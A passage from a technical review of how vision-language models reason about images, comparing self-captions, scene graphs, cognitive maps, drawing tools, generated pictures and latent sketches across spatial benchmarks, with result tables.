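| Location, hardest combined tasks | 29.33 | +17.33 | +7.17 | +32.00 |
| Category, perception | 83.67 | +1.33 | −6.17 | −2.00 |
| Category, memory | 78.59 | +4.72 | −5.27 | +6.27 |
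| Category, hardest combined tasks | 39.33 | +6.00 | +6.67 | +13.00 |

Weng and colleagues report that self-captions raised accuracy by an average of 18.31 points on location tasks and 3.54 on category tasks. On the easier combined tasks, gains were 3 to 10 points with error margins of nearly 8, so those results are weak evidence by themselves.

The baseline for location perception combines two kinds of question. The model scored 33.3% when naming an object's position, where guessing gives 25%, and 55.3% when comparing positions in two frames, where guessing gives 50%. It was therefore barely using the positions. With its own captions it scored about 73% on both, and with true captions it scored 99.3%.

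The language model scored 99.3% when it had the facts, so it could follow the instructions and work out the answer. The gap between 73% and 99.3% comes from the captions, which probably gave the wrong position about a quarter of the time. The model still named positions far more accurately in captions than in its answers to the task.

Weng and colleagues conclude that the model has the visual information but fails to use it in its reasoning, and that ordinary CoT prompts do too little to draw it out. Splitting the task may also explain part of the gain by making each request simpler, whether or not describing the image in words helps. The task prompt covers the eight categories, the four positions, the blank frames and fourteen possible answers before the question, while the caption prompt is only a request to say what one image shows. The same model can judge position when the question is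 short. In Zhang's tests, it answered 88.8% of CV-Bench's left/right and above/below questions correctly when answering directly.

The prompts may also have differed in how strongly they encouraged reasoning. The self-captioning code that Weng and colleagues print ends with "Let's think step by step," but the image prompt they print, labeled as an example from fine-tuning, doesn't include that sentence.

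### Larger models

Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment with two stronger models. The averages below cover five sets of location tasks and five sets of category tasks.

| Model | Location tasks, change with self-captions (points) | Category tasks, change with self-captions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +18.3 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | +22.1 | −5.6 |
| GPT-4o | +14.3 | −1.5 |

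The gains on location tasks did not shrink with model size. Self-captions raised GPT-4o's location perception score from 89.0% to 97.3%, so they can help even a model that already performs far above chance.

On category tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 1.4 to 11.3 points lower with its own captions on all five sets. True captions raised its accuracy on the same sets by 2 to 20 points. Its language side could use a correct caption, so the loss came from the captions it wrote. These captions apparently recorded the objects less accurately than the model identified them when it looked at the images while answering. Zhang measured the same kind of loss for depth.

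### Keeping the image beside the caption

Adding images to the captions lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on location perception from 73.0% to 54.5%. On category perception and memory, the model scored 5 to 6 points lower with both than in the image-only baseline. Weng and colleagues suggest that the images strain the model's limited attention or interfere with the text. The drop that Kaesberg and colleagues saw when they added pictures to their text puzzles fits this explanation.

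These results seem to conflict with the evidence that an open model's answer follows its text and ignores the image. If the answer depended only on the captions, the images would have made no difference. But Zhang's models had written, in their own replies, a relation that almost answered the question. A caption gives one fact about one frame in a long prompt, so the model still has to find the right frame and apply the instructions, and extra images may well distract it at that stage. No one has tested this explanation directly.

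A system that uses self-captions should leave the images out of the final step, at least for a small open model, but the model then can't recover anything the caption missed.

### Training a model to transcribe first

Developers can also train a model to describe images, instead of prompting it to. *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* (Park, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks in which text can express everything that matters in the image. In one, the model receives a table, either as a picture or as LaTeX typesetting code, and must read out the numbers between two cells, row by row. The easy examples involve 5 to 10 numbers and the hard ones 25 to 30.

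Researchers trained text and picture versions of an 8-billion-parameter VLM on 80,000 easy examples, then tested each on hard ones in the same format. The text version got 80% right, compared with 20% for the picture version. Both had learned the task, but only the text version could extend it to longer sequences.

Park and colleagues then tried three ways of closing this gap:

| Training on easy examples | What the model learns to do |
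|---|---|
| Text and image | Solve the task from either form, with only an implicit link between the two |
| Image via text | Copy the picture into text, then solve the task |
| Mix | All of the above in equal parts |

Transcribing the image first did much better on hard images than mixing text and image examples, but it tripled the length of the model's output. Mixing kept most of the gain without the extra length, because the model had learned to answer correctly from the image without transcribing it. The model trained on the mix nearly matched the model that worked from text on medium-length examples, with 15 to 20 numbers, but a gap remained on the hard ones.

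Three other tasks were too difficult for this to work: following a winding path through a table, finding a route through a grid with obstacles, and completing a visual analogy. After training on easy examples alone, no version of the model got more than 25% of the hard ones right. Park and colleagues then added hard examples in text form, but no hard pictures, and the model applied the difficult reasoning it had learned from text to images. With 120,000 training examples, it got 64% of the hard pictures right in the table task, 92% in the grid task and 35% in the analogy task.

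On the table and analogy tasks, a model that always transcribed the image first scored 20 to 30 points higher than the mixed model. Adding the word "Convert" to the prompt led the mixed model to write the transcription and closed the gap. So transcribing still helped on the harder problems, even though the mixed model could sometimes do without it.

Training has an advantage over a caption prompt because the model practices on correct transcriptions and can get better at reading the picture. But Park and colleagues chose images that text can reproduce completely, which isn't possible for a photograph of a cluttered room.

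### Descriptions that lower accuracy

The clearest evidence against describing the image first comes from Zhang, who tested the approach on depth. He used two prompts that put perception before reasoning, one in the user's message and the other at the start of the model's reply. He wrote down his predictions before running the tests. The table shows the average change from direct answering across seven open models. The CoT figures are averages of his results for the same models.

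| Questions | Ordinary CoT (points) | Perception first, in the reply (points) | Perception first, in the user's message (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue set (drawings balanced for size and height) | −0.5 | −4.2 | −4.5 |
| Depth in photographs | about −5 | −2.1 | −4.4 |

Neither prompt beat direct answering on either set. On the drawings, both did worse than ordinary CoT. On the photographs, the prompt in the reply recovered about half of the loss from CoT, but Zhang notes that it often led models to write nothing. This is close to answering directly, so part of the recovery may have come from skipping the description. The prompt in the user's message did produce descriptions, but they contained false claims about which shape overlapped which. Molmo-7B-D, which identifies overlaps well when it answers directly, lost 27.2 points.

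In another test, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking described the picture before seeing the question. Its accuracy on the cue set fell 10.1 points from the 88.7% it scores when answering directly. Its normal thinking, which comes after the question, lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The description may have left out which shape was in front or gotten it wrong, and the accuracy figure alone is not enough to tell which.

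### Which facts survive a caption

Weng and colleagues' models also wrote their captions without seeing the question, but their accuracy improved, probably because of what the caption prompt requested. It asked for each object's category and position and listed the eight categories and four positions to choose from. Every test question was about one of those two properties, so the captions were likely to include the relevant information.

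A natural, accurate description of two overlapping shapes can omit which one is in front, as in "A square and a hexagon overlap near the center." Prompting the model to give the depth order solves only half of the problem, because it must still read the overlap correctly. Judging depth order leaves less room for error than naming one of four corners. A caption that is slightly wrong about an object's place will usually still name the right corner, but a small misreading of one edge reverses the depth order.

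Other tasks resist captions even when the description is accurate, as with the face-recognition test and many of the tasks in BLINK.

Like the written relation in CoT, a caption helps when it is more accurate than what the model gets directly from the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named positions correctly about 73% of the time in captions and 33% in answers, so captions helped. Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognized categories more accurately from the image than it recorded them in captions, so captions hurt.

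The two studies are harder to compare because they differ in more than the kind of fact tested. Weng and colleagues' small model began near chance on location, where almost any change could help, while Zhang's thinking model began at 88.7%. However, GPT-4o's gain from 89.0% to 97.3% on location perception suggests that captioning can help even when a model starts out accurate. A stricter test would have one model caption the same images twice, once for position and once for depth, and compare its accuracy using each caption with its accuracy when answering directly.

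## Writing down a layout: scene graphs, coordinates and maps

A structured record lets the researcher choose what the model must describe before it answers, whereas a free-text caption leaves that choice to the model. The record can be a list of objects and relations, positions on a grid, or a fixed form. Such records help most when the model has to combine several facts to answer. They help little when the model misreads the one fact that decides the answer, because it fills in the record from the same image and makes the same mistake there.

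### Scene graphs in two queries

A scene graph lists the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. In *Enhancing Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ji, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) have the model write a scene graph before it answers. They first give it the image and the question, and ask for a graph in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, with only the objects, attributes and relations that matter for the question. A script extracts the JSON from the reply, or keeps the whole reply if it finds none. In a second query, they give the model the image, the question and the graph, and ask for the answer.

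Suppose the question is whether a chair or a lamp is closer to the camera. The graph might look like this:

```json
{
  "objects": ["chair", "lamp"],
  "attributes": {
    "chair": ["wooden", "fully visible"],
    "lamp": ["tall", "partly hidden by the chair"]
  },
  "relations": [["chair", "in front of", "lamp"]]
}
```

The last entry is a written relation like those in ordinary CoT, and it can also be false. The table shows accuracy on CV-Bench with direct answering and with the two queries.

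| Model | Method | Counting (%) | Left/right, above/below (%) | Depth order (%) | Relative distance (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Direct | 50.8 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 60.5 |
| | Scene graph | 64.2 | 73.7 | 66.2 | 69.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Direct | 54.4 | 55.1 | 74.0 | 31.3 | 53.8 |
| | Scene graph | 67.6 | 74.9 | 89.2 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | Direct | 64.0 | 77.1 | 51.8 | 14.8 | 52.2 |
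| | Scene graph | 36.8 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 52.5 | 53.6 |

Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, gained 21.9 points overall and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 7.5. PaliGemma 2 3B, a small Google model, gained on depth and distance but lost 27 points on counting and 15 on left/right and above/below.

Some of these direct scores are too low to be a fair baseline. Guessing would give 50% on the distance questions, yet Llama 4 Scout scored 31.3% and PaliGemma 2 scored 14.8%. Either the models systematically reversed their answers or the scoring method failed to parse many of them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's direct scores are also far below the 88.8% on left/right and above/below and 85.0% on depth that Zhang measured for the same model on the same benchmark. Even with a scene graph, the model scored lower than that, at 73.7% and 66.2%. Much of the gain may therefore come from the second query, which asks for the final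 answer in a set format.

Ji and colleagues report that simple CoT did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy, but they give no scores for it, so the size of the scene graph's advantage over it is unknown. They also report, again without figures, that asking for the graph and the answer in one prompt significantly lowered accuracy. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the model takes a shortcut to the answer, though "shortcut" is the better word because prompting alone involves no reward. Another difficulty with this explanation is that, by their account, the model often included the correct answer in its reply to the first query anyway, and the second query mainly put the answer into a form they could score.

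Worked examples caused a similar problem. When each example contained a graph and its answer together, Llama 4 Scout copied the example's graph almost word for word and changed only the answer. The fix was to leave the answers out of the examples for the first query and include them for the second. With four examples written as a conversation, the model reached 77.7%, two points above the version without examples.

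The method also raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on SAT, the dataset about spatial relations and motion, from 69.4% to 74.4%. For questions with two successive images, the graph can record whether each object moved left, right or stayed still. Adding five worked examples brought the score to 77.7%.

More elaborate records did worse on CV-Bench. Adding a confidence level to every entry lowered the score by about a point, as did asking the model to match objects to coordinates and back. Having the model reason in program code on top of the graph lowered the score to 51.6%, slightly below direct answering.

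### Drawing a map before answering

A scene graph names relations between objects but doesn't place them in a common space. Yang and colleagues found that their models most often got this kind of layout wrong. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to explain its errors on VSI-Bench and reviewed 163 of them by hand. About 71% came from faulty spatial reasoning, which they define as misjudged distances, directions and sizes, or a failure to convert the camera's view into a layout of the room.

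In one video, the camera panned right from the edge of a bed to a window. Asked about someone who walks from the door to the bed, the model replied that the person must turn right to face the window. The correct turn was left, because the person arrives facing a different way from the camera. (The model wrote these explanations after the fact, so they may not describe how it reached its answers.)

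A cognitive map is a written layout, usually a grid seen from above, that places objects at coordinates. Suppose a model has watched a video of a room and must say whether the chair or the lamp is closer to the door. It might first write:

- door: (3, 1)
- chair: (2, 3)
- lamp: (6, 3)

The chair is then √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 cells from the door and the lamp is √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6 cells away, so the answer is the chair. The model may have seen the three objects at different moments in the video, and the map puts them on one grid before the model compares them.

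Yang and colleagues found that drawing a map improved answers to distance questions, although CoT and two other text-based prompting methods did not improve the overall score. In their maps, the models placed nearby objects correctly relative to each other more reliably than objects far apart. A model could, for instance, map each half of a room correctly but join the halves at the wrong angle, so that distances within each half would be right but a route from one half to the other would be wrong.

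### Maps in MindCube

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether a map helps, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 1,050 questions from MindCube. The questions are grouped by how the camera moved between photographs. In Rotation, it turned on the spot; in Around, it moved around the objects; and in Among, it moved between objects that surround a central one.

They used plain maps, which give only the positions of objects, and detailed maps, which also give camera positions and the directions objects and cameras face. They gave the model a correct detailed map instead of the photographs, but it still had the photographs when it drew its own map.

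| What the model received and wrote | All (%) | Rotation (%) | Among (%) | Around (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs; answer only | 37.8 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 45.2 |
| Photographs; reasoning, then answer | 40.5 | 32.0 | 36.0 | 58.0 |
| Photographs; own plain map, reasoning, answer | 41.3 | 25.0 | 39.7 | 58.4 |
| Photographs; own detailed map, reasoning, answer | 40.6 | 21.0 | 43.0 | 50.4 |
| Correct detailed map; answer only | 32.0 | 35.0 | 30.5 | 33.2 |
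| Correct detailed map; reasoning, then answer | 41.4 | 37.0 | 41.7 | 44.4 |

With a correct map and no written reasoning, the model scored 32.0%, about what guessing gives on the full benchmark. Turning a map into an answer takes several steps, such as finding the viewpoint, working out which way it faces and reading off what lies in that direction. The model apparently could not do all these steps at once, and reasoning raised its score by 9.4 points. This fits the earlier finding that thinking helped most with changes of viewpoint in scenes described in text.

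The model's own maps were mostly wrong. Wang and colleagues counted a map as fully correct if every pairwise relation between objects matched the true layout after the best possible alignment. By this measure, 7.43% of the plain maps and 0.10% of the detailed ones were correct. Even so, the model answered 434 questions correctly with its own plain map and 435 with the correct detailed map.

The similar totals are hard to interpret because the model no longer had the photographs when it received the correct map, but they suggest that a 3-billion-parameter model benefits little from even a correct map. Drawing a plain map produced only nine more correct answers than reasoning alone, and drawing a detailed map produced one more, so chance could explain both differences. Accuracy rose on the Among questions, where the model has to combine views from several places, but fell by 7 to 11 points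 on Rotation compared with reasoning alone.

Training changed accuracy much more than prompting did. Wang and colleagues prepared 10,000 worked examples with correct maps and reasoning, and used them to train the same model to draw a map and then reason from it. Its accuracy rose from 37.8% to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.3%.

Only part of that 20-point gain comes from the maps. The paper's introduction gives a gain of 5.1 points for training on maps and reasoning together and 2.8 points for training on reasoning alone, probably measured against the same model trained to give only answers. If so, training on this type of question accounts for about 15 of the 20 points, and the maps for two or three. Such training can also teach a model which answers are likely, as the gray-image tests by Kancheti and colleagues suggested.

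### Input from depth and 3D models

A record that the VLM writes itself has the same limit as a caption, but a separate depth or 3D model could add information that the VLM lacks. Ji and colleagues tried this by giving Llama 4 Scout scene-graph prompts along with a depth map from Depth Anything V2, a model that estimates how far away each part of a picture is.

| Task | Scene graph (%) | Scene graph and depth map (%) |
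|---|---|---|
| Depth order | 89.2 | 89.4 |
| Relative distance | 73.5 | 71.3 |
| Left/right, above/below | 74.9 | 59.1 |
| Counting | 67.6 | 47.0 |

Adding the depth map barely changed accuracy on depth questions and lowered it by 16 to 21 points on the two tasks that don't need depth. The depth information was in the input, but the VLM had to interpret it from another picture.

An older method also returns the 3D model's output as pictures. Zhou, Meng and Chen (2024), in *I Know About "Up"!*, used Zero-1-to-3, which takes one image and generates a possible view of the scene from another angle. They gave LLaVA-1.5-13B, an early open VLM, a generated view in place of the original and asked whether statements such as "the apple is to the left of the banana" were true.

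On one set of photographs, LLaVA scored 70.3% with the original image, 81.8% with a generated view from the left, and 89.2% when the prompt also explained the view. Stitching several generated views into one picture lowered the score to 55.6%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the combined picture held too many elements for the model to tell apart.

These gains are weak evidence of better spatial reasoning, for three reasons. Some of the false statements mention an object that isn't in the picture, so a model can reject them without judging any spatial relation. The explanatory prompt also names the object at the center of the view, and Zhou and colleagues did not test a similar prompt with the original image alone. Finally, changing the viewpoint can change whether one object is left of or in front of another, so the original label should sometimes be wrong for a generated view.

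Extra views did not help on MindCube either. Wang and colleagues inserted one or two intermediate frames from recorded video between the photographs, and accuracy stayed at 37.9% and 37.8%. These frames were real, so poor image generation can't explain the result.

### A fixed form for depth order

The records described so far mostly let the model decide which relations to write. Zhang tested a stricter form on overlapping shapes. Before answering, the models had to complete a JSON object with the names of both shapes, the coordinates of a box around each, which shape is covered, and which is in front. They produced valid JSON on 97–100% of questions.

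The table compares this form with direct answering and ordinary CoT on Synthetic Depth, where the front shape is also the larger one, and on the twins, where it never is. The last column shows how often the "front" entry named the correct shape.

| Model | Synthetic Depth: direct → CoT → JSON (%) | Twins: direct → CoT → JSON (%) | "Front" entry correct: Synthetic Depth / twins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
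| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.8 → 57.4 → 71.6 | 51.5 → 52.0 → 52.2 | 73.6 / 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.6 → 66.4 → 79.6 | 54.0 → 57.6 → 59.2 | 56.9 / 60.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 90.2 → 63.4 → 83.0 | 63.4 → 66.6 → 69.2 | 75.6 / 59.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 63.4 → 59.6 → 62.8 | 63.4 → 58.6 → 51.0 | 61.3 / 56.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 89.6 → 75.4 → 92.0 | 88.2 → 73.6 → 85.0 | 56.1 / 72.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.8 → 60.4 → 74.0 | 81.1 → 78.6 → 66.1 | 75.4 / 58.8 |
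| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.0 → 59.6 → 56.0 | 56.6 → 64.1 → 61.6 | 55.9 / 59.8 |

On Synthetic Depth, five models scored 13 to 20 points higher with the form than with ordinary CoT. Across the seven models, however, direct answers had the highest average, at 77.1%, compared with 74.1% for the form and 63.2% for CoT. Only Molmo-7B-D did significantly better with the form than with direct answers, by 2.4 points.

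The twins test more clearly whether the models read the overlap, and on them the form was no better than CoT on average. Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads the overlap fairly well when it answers directly, fell from 81.1% to 66.1% with the form. Its "front" entry was right on only 58.8% of the twins. The upper shape is in front in half of these drawings, but individual models named it in only 20–46% of them. Zhang concludes that the form largely records the "lower is closer" shortcut. Asking for the boxes first may even encourage this, since the model writes down each shape's vertical position just before choosing the one in front.

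The form's gains on Synthetic Depth also don't always come from a more accurate record. Molmo-7B-D's "front" entry was correct on 56.1% of those drawings, but its answers were correct on 92.0%, so it must have answered correctly on at least a third of the drawings after naming the wrong shape in front. Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows a smaller gap of the same kind. For these two models, the form seems to have avoided some of the harm caused by free prose because their answers did not follow what they wrote.

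### Reading the answer off the written relation

A structured record can still help with the last step, matching a relation to the question. Zhang tested this by having a fixed rule, instead of the model, do that step. The rule converted the last relation that his two judge models had found in an open model's ordinary CoT into an answer. If the CoT stated no relation, he kept the model's own answer. The table gives averages for seven open models.

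| Questions | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | Rule applied to the written relation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue set | 64.5 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Synthetic Depth, clearly visible overlaps | 78.1 | 65.0 | 65.1 |
| Depth in photographs | 81.3 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The rule helped on the cue set, where models often get the relation right but the answer wrong. Molmo-7B-D's accuracy, for example, rose from 75.1% with CoT to 90.4% with the rule, slightly above the 88.2% it scored when answering directly. On Synthetic Depth and on photographs, the rule gave almost the same accuracy as CoT. Most of the models' errors there came from a wrong relation, which the rule cannot correct.

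## Sketching and images as reasoning steps

Captions, scene graphs and written maps turn the image into text before the model reasons about it. Other methods keep part of the reasoning visual by having the model draw on the image, enlarge parts of it, generate new pictures, or compute hidden vectors that take the place of pictures. These steps have helped most when a picture held information the model could not extract by itself, such as the output of a specialist depth model, and on some tasks where the model must track a position that changes with every move. In many other tests, removing the intermediate picture barely changed the answers.

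### Drawing with code

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual SKETCHPAD*, gave GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o a way to draw by writing Python code. The method needs no training. A prompt describes the available drawing functions, and the model then repeats three steps:

- Thought: the model plans what to draw next.
- Action: it writes code for the drawing, and the system runs the code.
- Observation: the system adds the resulting picture to the model's input.

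Each step *t* adds the plan *p*ₜ, the code *a*ₜ and the new picture *o*ₜ₊₁ to the full input *c*ₜ, so the next input is *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *p*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁). The loop runs until the model decides it has enough information to answer. Unlike ordinary CoT, the loop gives the model new visual tokens partway through the reasoning.

In one geometry problem, the model has to find the angle EIC in a diagram. It plans to add a line IX parallel to the existing line BD, then edits the code that produced the diagram, and the system returns the updated diagram. The model can then use the rules for angles between parallel lines to work out EIC. Hu and colleagues supplied the code for each original diagram, so the model did not have to read the points' positions from the picture.

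| Mathematics task | GPT-4o alone (%) | GPT-4o with sketches (%) | Change (points) | GPT-4 Turbo, change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 62.5 | 66.7 | +4.2 | +8.3 |
| Maximum flow through a network | 25.0 | 66.3 | +41.3 | +64.0 |
| Whether two networks have the same structure | 50.8 | 65.3 | +14.5 | +35.1 |
| Whether two points in a network connect | 96.1 | 98.4 | +2.3 | +31.6 |
| Convexity of a function | 87.2 | 94.9 | +7.7 | +20.3 |
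| Parity of a function | 84.4 | 94.7 | +10.3 | −9.0 |
| Winner of a chess game | 61.1 | 64.6 | +3.5 | +13.8 |

The paper gives GPT-4o's average gain as 11.2 points in one place and 12.7 in another, and the seven rows average 12.0. The maximum-flow task accounts for half of that 12.0-point average, and the other six rows average 7.1.

Except for geometry, these problems start as text, with a network given as a table of numbers, a function as a formula, and a chess position in chess notation. The sketch turns that text into a picture. The gains are therefore weak evidence about questions that start from a photograph, which Hu and colleagues tested separately.

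| Vision task | GPT-4o alone (%) | GPT-4o with sketches (%) | Change (points) | GPT-4 Turbo, change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench (small details) | 66.0 | 80.3 | +14.3 | +18.5 |
| MMVP (differences that CLIP misses) | 85.3 | 86.3 | +1.0 | +2.3 |
| BLINK relative depth | 71.8 | 83.9 | +12.1 | +2.4 |
| BLINK spatial relations | 72.0 | 81.1 | +9.1 | +11.9 |
| BLINK jigsaw | 64.0 | 70.7 | +6.7 | +3.8 |
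| BLINK visual correspondence | 73.3 | 80.8 | +7.5 | +3.5 |
| BLINK semantic correspondence | 48.6 | 58.3 | +9.7 | +11.5 |

### What the specialist models contributed

For photographs, many of Sketchpad's drawing functions call specialist vision models. One finds objects and draws numbered boxes around them, another covers each object with a colored, numbered mask, and a third estimates depth. Other functions crop, enlarge or overlay images. The gains in the second table therefore reflect both the information from the specialist models and any benefit of sketching.

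The depth result depends mostly on a specialist. A good depth map almost answers BLINK's depth questions. Both models relied on the depth tool for them, yet GPT-4o gained 12.1 points and GPT-4 Turbo only 2.4. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading of the depth map. Llama 4 Scout likewise gained almost nothing on depth order when Ji and colleagues added a depth map to its scene graph. (The set is small, so GPT-4o's gain is at most 18 questions.)

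Hu and colleagues also compared Sketchpad with two simpler ways of using specialist models. Set-of-Mark (SoM) overlays numbered masks on the image once, before the model starts. Visprog has a language model write a whole program of specialist calls in advance, and the model can't change it after seeing a result. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy with each.

| Method | V\*Bench (%) | BLINK depth (%) | BLINK relations (%) |
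|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 66.0 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| Masked image only (SoM) | 49.0 | 62.9 | 83.2 |
| Masked image and original (SoM) | 68.1 | 75.0 | 82.5 |
| Visprog | 32.4 | 46.8 | 37.8 |
| Sketchpad | 80.3 | 83.9 | 81.1 |

On spatial relations, overlaying segmentation masks once did as well as Sketchpad's full loop, so the improvement probably comes from the segmentation model's marks. On depth and small details, Sketchpad did much better than masks because the model could request a depth map or a crop instead. Visprog's low scores show that access to specialist vision models is not enough. If a detector misses an object, a fixed program carries the error through to the answer, whereas a model that sees the detector's boxes may notice it.

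Choosing what to draw does not seem to be the main difficulty. Two people judged 92.8% of GPT-4o's plans for the vision tasks to be valid, and most errors came from the specialists or from mistakes on simple visual questions. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o's finished sketches to LLaVA-NeXT-13B, a weaker open model, its geometry score rose from 11.1% to 22.2%, but its convexity score stayed at 50%.

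### Marks on the input image

A simpler approach is to mark the image in advance and tell the model to use the marks. *Forgotten Polygons* (Rudman, Golovanevsky et al., 2025) tested this by asking models to count the sides of shapes. Every model tested could state in text that a heptagon has seven sides, but most could not count the sides in a picture.

They marked each side with a number or letter and compared a direct question with a cued prompt, which told the model to reason from the marks. The table gives GPT-4o's results for a regular heptagon and for an arrow on top of a plus sign, which together form a 15-sided shape. For the unmarked images, the second number is for an ordinary CoT prompt.

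| Marks | Heptagon: direct → cued (%) | Arrow on plus sign: direct → cued (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in order | 43 → 100 | 88 → 99 |
| Random numbers | 31 → 100 | 3 → 77 |
| Letters in order | 59 → 100 | 14 → 99 |
| Random letters | 7 → 93 | 3 → 96 |
| None | 22 → 41 | 0 → 1 |

The paper's summary gives the rise from 7% to 93% as a result for irregular polygons, but in the detailed results it is for the regular heptagon with random letters. The improvement required both the letters and a step-by-step prompt. GPT-4o received the letters under both prompts, so they alone did not produce the gain, and a step-by-step prompt alone left GPT-4o at 1% on the unmarked 15-sided shape.

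Ordered number labels reveal the answer, because the highest number is the number of sides. With random letters, the model has to list the labels and count them. It reads characters instead of tracing an outline, which fits Levental's finding that models locate characters far better than plain squares.

However, someone has to find all the sides first in order to place one mark on each. The method is more useful for diagrams that come with labels. On MathVerse, a set of geometry problems with labeled figures, five models averaged 39.5% with direct answering, 41.5% with ordinary CoT and 45.3% with the cued prompt. Open models also gained less on unfamiliar shapes. On the 15-sided shape with random letters, Qwen2-VL, Molmo and Janus-Pro all scored 2% or lower with the cued prompt.

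### Zooming and looking back

Some newer systems let the model choose what to look at without having it draw anything. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a harness (software that supplies a model's input and carries out its commands) that stores every image the model has received. The model can ask for an enlarged view of any region, retrieve earlier images to compare them, or read the exact color values of pixels. The system uses no specialist vision model.

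Han and colleagues tested VISTA on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number that first-time human players need, and the maximum is 100. Claude Opus 5.0 scored 40.68 in the official setup and 100 with VISTA. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they added VISTA's components one at a time.

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
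| Official setup, with game states as text | 13.33 |
| Images instead of text | 47.32 |
| More actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82 |
| Notes that the model keeps for itself | 70.05 |
| Stored images that the model can inspect | 94.10 |
| Exact pixel values | 99.00 |

Storing images and letting the model inspect them raised the score by 24 points, even though the model automatically received only the last image after each action instead of up to seven. With the full harness in place, replacing the images with text grids made little difference to the score. The form of the input therefore seems to matter less than whether the model can look again at what it needs.

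VISTA also helped with single images. On 39 questions about mazes and tangled lines, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 41.0% to 63.2%, a gain of about nine questions. Exact color values may explain part of this, since they let a model follow a line without relying on visual judgment. Han and colleagues also note that the public games may have been in the models' training data, since both models came out after the games. When they rendered the same games in 3D, the score fell to 84.12 and the model needed many more actions.

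Looking again works with VISTA, possibly because the model inspects images before it chooses each move. It barely helped Zhang's models, which looked again after they had finished reasoning.

Pointing to a location may provide some of the same benefit without creating a new image. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) trains models on synthetic data to include the coordinates of relevant evidence in their reasoning. On tests of spatial relations, its 4-billion-parameter models performed about as well as the 27-billion-parameter model from the same family, and sometimes better. But written coordinates don't guarantee that a model has examined the image, since ViGoRL-Spatial also wrote them for a blank gray one.

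### Generating pictures between sentences

A model that can output images can sketch without writing drawing code. In *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to alternate between writing a sentence and generating a picture of the situation it describes, a method they call Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought (MVoT). They started from Anole-7B, which represents an image as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list and generates those tokens the same way it generates words. Each new sentence or picture depends on the sentences and pictures before it.

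Ordinary training treats every wrong image token as equally wrong, even one that looks almost the same as the right one. MVoT adds a penalty called token discrepancy loss:

*L*_D = Σᵢ *S*ᵢ · *P*ᵢ

For the *i*-th image token, *P*ᵢ lists the model's probability for each possible token, and *S*ᵢ lists how far each of those tokens is from the correct one in the space of image features. The penalty is small for choosing a slightly different shade of ice, but large for drawing a hole where ice should be.

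Li and colleagues tested MVoT on three grid tasks with known moves. In the maze task, the model receives a maze and a list of moves and must say where they lead. They compared MVoT with the same base model trained on the same tasks either to answer directly or to reason in text that gives object positions as coordinates.

| Training of Anole-7B | Maze (%) | Installing a printer (%) | Frozen lake (%) |
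|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 71.7 | 72.5 | about 78 |
| Text CoT | over 95 | over 95 | below direct |
| MVoT | 93.0 | 95.1 | 85.6 |

Pictures did not beat text on the first two tasks. On the frozen lake, where a player must avoid holes in the ice, text CoT required the model to write down the position of every hole, and 90.8% of its errors came from wrong hole coordinates. Text CoT's accuracy fell from 94.0% on 3 × 3 grids to 39.1% on 6 × 6 grids. These errors are again false written statements about the scene. A picture can keep the holes in place from one step to the next without naming their positions.

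GPT-4o, which Li and colleagues did not train, improved much more on the same task, from 46.6% with text CoT to 80.2% when it received visual thoughts in a tool-use loop.

Generated pictures of real places have helped less. In *CVSBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can connect a street photograph with a satellite image of the same place. Most VLMs can't generate pictures, so the researchers made them with separate depth and image-generation models.

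| What they added | Improvement on the main comparison set (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained text reasoning | about 1.75 |
| Depth image | 1.23 |
| Generated overhead view | 3.34 |

They conclude that visual imagination has much greater potential than text. However, the depth images did worse than the trained text reasoning, and the overhead views beat it by only about 1.6. Anything the images contributed also came from the outside models, not from the VLM imagining a scene.

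### Hidden visual states

Generating a full picture takes many tokens, so other methods have the model produce only internal vectors, often called latents. These are the same kind of vectors an image encoder produces, and the model reasons with them without turning them into a visible picture.

*Latent Sketchpad* (2025) adds a small network, the vision head, to an existing VLM. As the model reasons, the vision head predicts the vectors that an encoder would produce for the next sketch. Training pushes these vectors toward the encoder's output for the correct sketch while the VLM's parameters stay fixed. A separate decoder can turn the vectors into a drawing, but only for people to inspect.

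Two VLMs were trained on 47,800 mazes with worked solutions in text and pictures, then tested on planning routes through 500 new mazes with text reasoning alone or with sketches.

| Model | Text CoT (%) | With latent sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 70.0 | 72.2 |
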